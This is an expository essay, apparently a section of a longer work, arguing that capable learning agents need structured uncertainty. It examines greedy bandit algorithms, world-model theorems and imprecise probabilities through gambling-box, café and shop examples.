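1. A capable agent makes many choices, and what it learns from early ones can improve later ones.
2. Its choices affect what it learns.
3. To choose well, it must therefore know how its predictions would change after each possible observation.
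4. The one-step predictive doesn't contain this information.
5. A capable agent therefore keeps structured uncertainty, meaning a record from which it can work out how its predictions would change after each possible observation.

The gambling-box example proves premise 4, with one qualification. If a program plays only green boxes, its forecast is always 0.9 times the probability that the box is good, so it can store only the forecast and divide by 0.9 to recover its belief. The two hypotheses are built into its fixed rule for updating. If the program might also be holding a brown box, a stored 0.45 is ambiguous, and dividing by 0.9 no longer reliably recovers the belief. So "keeps" in the conclusion must cover the agent's fixed rules as well as its changing memory.

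Premises 1 and 2 are true of some agents and false of others. A player with one coin has no later choice to improve, and an investor can see the price of a share without buying it. But the investor still has to revise a forecast when the price moves, and that takes a record of how the forecast depends on the evidence. An agent needs such a record to learn from an observation after it arrives, and to explore deliberately it must also use the record beforehand, to decide whether the observation is worth having. Many objections to the argument show that an agent can do without using the record beforehand, but they don't show that it can learn without the record.

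### When a greedy agent does well enough

With few rounds left, exploring may not increase the expected total reward. Even when it does, the gain may be too small to justify the computation needed to find it. In the two-round problem with a Beta(1,1) belief, trying the unknown arm gained only 0.008 on average, so an agent should take the safe arm if the effort of working this out would outweigh that gain. Someone has to know that the gain is so small, but that can be the designer instead of the agent.

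Varied circumstances can also make deliberate exploration unnecessary. Suppose a café promotes either tea or juice each day. The extra sales from promoting a drink are β times x, plus noise, where x is +1 on hot days and −1 on cold days, and each drink has its own unknown β. A greedy café promotes the drink with the higher estimated β on hot days and the other drink on cold days, so it regularly promotes both and soon corrects its estimates if they are in the wrong order. If every day were hot, unlucky early results could lead it to stop promoting the better drink forever.

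Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, state the general condition, which they call covariate diversity. Let X be the list of features the agent observes before each choice, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. For every direction u, the smallest eigenvalue of

E[XXᵀ · 1{X·u ≥ 0}]

must be at least some fixed positive number. (The indicator 1{…} is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise.) In other words, whatever the agent currently believes, each option must look best for a group of cases varied enough to teach the agent about all the features. Bastani and colleagues prove that with two options and rewards that are linear in the features, a greedy agent's regret then grows as slowly as that of the best exploring algorithms. They also cite a test on 524 public data sets in which the greedy algorithm beat a wide range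 of bandit algorithms on more than 400.

If one drink might be more popular in all weather, the café's model needs a constant term. Covariate diversity then fails however much the weather varies, because the estimates could favour the same drink every day. The greedy café may still succeed, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) work out exactly when the greedy algorithm fails on problems with a finite list of possible reward functions. Suppose a shop displays one of two products each day. It knows that A sells 5 a day on average and that B averages either 8 or 3. B really averages 8 but sells poorly on its first day, so the shop concludes that B averages 3 and displays A from then on. Both hypotheses about B predict the same sales for A, so the shop never discovers its mistake. Slivkins and colleagues call the false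 hypothesis a decoy, meaning that its best option is not truly the best but has exactly the average reward the decoy predicts.

There would be no decoy if the shop instead knew that one product sold 4 on average and the other 6, but not which was which. Displaying the worse product for long enough would then reveal that the other one is better. Slivkins and colleagues prove that without a decoy, a greedy agent's regret grows only logarithmically with time. With a decoy, some starting data give the agent a chance, possibly a very small one, of getting stuck forever, so its expected regret grows in proportion to time. They add that almost any sensible algorithm succeeds in problems without decoys, so the greedy agent succeeds there because those problems are easy.

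They find that greed fails in almost all instances of several standard bandit problems, including those where rewards are linear in the features of the options. When the agent also sees varied information before each choice, greed can succeed or fail. Greed tends to do well when there are very many nearly optimal options, since an agent that wrongly abandons one good option soon finds another.

These results limit premise 3, because a greedy agent never considers how new data would change its predictions. It still has to update those predictions when data arrive, so the café has to keep running totals for each drink, and the shop has to compare each product's sales with every account on its list. An agent has to keep track of even more if it can't tell in advance whether its circumstances will give it varied enough data without deliberate exploration. Bastani and colleagues propose an algorithm,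 Greedy-First, that starts out greedy and switches to exploring if a statistical test shows that its estimates aren't converging fast enough. To run that test, the agent has to measure its own ignorance by tracking how varied its data on each option have been.

### Histories, policies and learning targets

Instead of keeping hypotheses, an agent could store everything it has observed and recompute its forecast whenever it needs one. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the history of observations, actions and rewards is sufficient for computing the belief state. But the right forecast for a given history depends on the gambling box, so the agent also needs a rule that turns histories into forecasts. Together, the history and the rule are a structured record. The objection therefore shows that an agent need not store a posterior, but it doesn't refute the conclusion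 as stated in step 5.

Storing the history also takes more memory and computation as data accumulates. If an agent with a million observations imagined 1,000 futures before each choice and reread its history for each future, it would process a billion entries per choice. *From Predictions to Decisions* allows for an agent that keeps all its data in memory but calls this impractical when there is a lot of data, because many applications need memory and computation per step to stay fixed.

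A trained policy is a harder case, because it may act well without being able to forecast anything. With 100 coins, a program can follow the best plan for the green box using four internal states: no result yet, one failure, stopped after two failures, and paid. It earns the full 38.61 dollars on average without containing any probabilities, because its programmer worked out the value of the first coin in advance.

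If the player has 200 coins, the right rule is to stop after three failures, but the program still stops after two. If the box returns one dollar instead of two, the player should keep every coin, but the program still inserts the first. The program keeps only the distinctions that matter for the best decisions in one game, and it can't determine which ones would matter in another. An agent that had kept the two hypotheses could solve all three versions.

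Training can produce agents that explore without being instructed to. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained agents on bandits and gridworlds with a purely greedy objective. The agents learned to seek information when the environment had recurring structure and the agents had memory. Exploration disappeared when the researchers removed either one. An agent without memory has no reason to explore because it can't use what it finds out.

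Kuo (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, reports that agents trained across many tasks can come close to Bayes-optimal behaviour without learning compact, readable belief states. Adding a component trained to predict observations brought their internal states closer to the Bayesian belief, even when both kinds of agent behaved optimally. In harder tasks that required actively seeking information, only the agents with the predictive component learned the optimal policy. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) reports a related weakness in agents trained on total reward alone, which got stuck not exploring when exploration meant giving up early reward. A readable posterior is therefore not necessary for good behaviour, but training an agent to predict seems to help most where exploration is hardest. These results show what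 agents learn easily under current training methods, and don't establish what a capable agent must have.

A further objection is that an agent doesn't need to learn everything about its environment. In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021) ask which information an agent should seek and retain. They treat information as a means to reward, to be weighed against the effort of getting it, and call what the agent sets out to learn the learning target. Suppose a bandit problem has 1,000 arms. Recording every arm's average reward to three decimal places takes about 10,000 bits, but recording which arm is best takes only about 10. The target can also be a good arm instead of the best one. If the agent can see an arm's true average after one try, it needs about 10 tries to find an arm in the top tenth, but it must try all 1,000 to be sure of the best.

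An agent with a modest target has less to learn, but its record must usually distinguish more hypotheses than the target does. The phone technician needs to know only whether the fault is D, because faults A, B and C all call for a new battery. Suppose the technician records only a 0.75 chance of a battery fault and a 0.25 chance of a software fault. The answers "neither A nor B" and "neither A nor C" together prove that the fault is D, but the technician can't work this out from those two numbers. The technician can safely merge two faults only if they call for the same repair and give the same probability to each answer that might still come.

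### Inferring a model from competence

Several recent papers try to replace the informal argument with a proof by assuming that an agent performs well and deducing what it must contain. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that receives goals such as "reach state s, then take action a and end up in state s′". The depth of a goal is the number of such steps the agent must complete in order. The agent's failure rate δ is at most 0.1, for example, if its chance of success on every goal up to depth n is at least 90 per cent of the best achievable.

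The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent observes fully, whose transition probabilities don't change, and in which the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent's choices aren't random. If P is the true probability that action a in state s leads to s′, someone who can only watch how the agent responds to different goals can calculate an estimate P̂ with

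|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.45 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.074 at depth 101 and 0.023 at depth 1,001.

The brown gambling box shows how the proof works. Before inserting any of the next 100 coins, the agent must choose whether to aim for at most k payouts or more than k. An agent that chooses well picks "more than k" when k is 44 or less and "at most k" when k is 45 or more, so the value of k at which it switches reveals that 45 holes are open. Richens and colleagues conclude that any agent trained to handle a wide range of long tasks must have learned a model of the world. They also prove that this doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results, because the optimal behaviour of such an agent puts no limits on the transition probabilities.

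They tested the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agent learned to achieve deeper goals. So the result does not depend strictly on that assumption, at least in small environments.

However, the recovered model is a single set of transition probabilities, whereas a posterior assigns a probability to each of many such sets. The theorem also covers only agents that have already learned how the world works, so it doesn't apply to a player who has just drawn a green box. If that player has to choose between two goals, getting at most 45 payouts or getting more than 45, either choice will almost certainly fail with one of the two green boxes. Someone who knew which box it was would almost certainly succeed.

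Richens and colleagues describe a variant for agents that may be wrong about the world. It assumes that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, and it recovers that model. But it still assumes one fixed set of probabilities, so it misreads an agent that is unsure. Suppose an analyst uses the switching point to infer the green-box player's chance of a payout:

| Player's belief that the box is good | Player's forecast for the next coin | Switching point with 100 coins | Chance the analyst infers |
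|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 0.44 | k = 0 | About 0 |
| 51% | 0.46 | k = 83 | About 0.83 |

The player's belief hardly changes, but the analyst's estimate jumps from one hypothesis almost to the other. Richens and colleagues also say that their theorem proves only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to worlds they can't fully observe, provided the failure rate is below one half. The extension depends on goals that refer to hidden states, and an agent can achieve such goals without ever knowing it. Cifuentes points out that if goals referred only to observations, an optimal agent might not need to know the underlying world. Similarly, a player can ignore how the holes are arranged in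 the brown box's wheel.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, comes closest to proving the conclusion of the argument. In this theorem the agent observes the world only partly, and it has to bet on future observations. The hidden part of the world can be a fact that never changes, such as which box the player holds, so beliefs about it can be beliefs about hypotheses. Compare two bets for a player who has seen the colour of the box but may have forgotten it:

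| Bet | Chance with the brown box | Chance with the green box |
|---|---|---|
| The next coin pays | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Between 3 and 6 of the next 10 coins pay | 0.80 | 0.006 |

Forgetting the colour doesn't hurt the player on the first bet, because betting against a payout is right for both boxes. On the second bet, a player who has forgotten the colour must bet the same way for both. Always betting "no" wins about 99 per cent of the time with the green box but only 20 per cent with the brown one, where betting "yes" would win 80 per cent.

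Nayebi turns this into a lower bound on the loss. Suppose an event has a probability of at least ½ + γ after one history and at most ½ − γ after another. If an agent's memory is the same after both histories, its average success rate over the two is below the best achievable by a fraction of at least 2γ/(1 + 2γ). For the ten-coin bet, γ is just under 0.3, so the agent's success rate is at least 37 per cent below the best achievable. An agent that does better than this must distinguish the two histories.

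These bets show only whether the agent's probability is above or below one half, since it bets "yes" at both 0.6 and 0.9. Nayebi therefore also lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and varies that chance. The chance at which the agent switches from one to the other gives its probability for the event. If the events include sequences of observations, these switching points reveal the agent's joint predictions, and therefore how its forecasts would change after each result. An agent that does well on enough of these choices therefore has structured uncertainty, whether it stores a posterior, a history or a representation that nobody can interpret.

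Nayebi stresses that such results depend on the tasks. A player who only bets on the next coin can forget the colour, and the four-state program can win the 100-coin game without being able to answer questions about ten coins. The argument is therefore sound if "capable" means able to do well on many different tasks whose best choices depend on the hypotheses, but not if it means only earning a high reward on the tasks the agent was built for.

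### Structured uncertainty is not imprecise uncertainty

An agent's uncertainty is imprecise if the agent has a range or set of probabilities for an event instead of a single number. This is independent of whether the uncertainty is structured, so the argument is not a case for imprecise probabilities. The table describes four players who hold a green box. The two imprecise players think its chance of paying is between 0.36 and 0.54. The structured one thinks so because it puts the chance that the box is good between 0.4 and 0.6.

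| Player | First coin | Second coin after a payout | Second coin after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise and structured | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Precise and unstructured | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Imprecise and structured | 0.36 to 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.06 to 0.12 |
| Imprecise and unstructured | 0.36 to 0.54 | 0.36 to 0.54 | 0.36 to 0.54 |

The first player can value the experiment and the second can't, although both have exact probabilities. The last player's range expresses doubt about the box but doesn't show what the player would learn from a coin, so replacing a number with a range doesn't supply the missing information. Nayebi's proofs use exact probabilities, as did all the calculations that found the right way to play the boxes. There may be other reasons to prefer ranges, such as the choices people make with Ellsberg's urn, but the need to explore isn't one of them. If anything, it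 counts against ranges, because agents that use them may refuse free evidence.

Requiring an agent to give exact probabilities for all events would not collapse its hypotheses into one number. Those events include every sequence of results, so the agent would also have the joint predictive distribution, which captures how the results depend on one another.

Training an agent only on its next forecast neither favours nor discourages keeping the hypotheses apart, since the first two players have the same expected log loss on the first coin. On the second coin, the structured player's expected loss is 0.30 and the unstructured player's is 0.69. Training for accurate forecasts therefore favours keeping the hypotheses apart as soon as the agent has to forecast a second coin from the same box.
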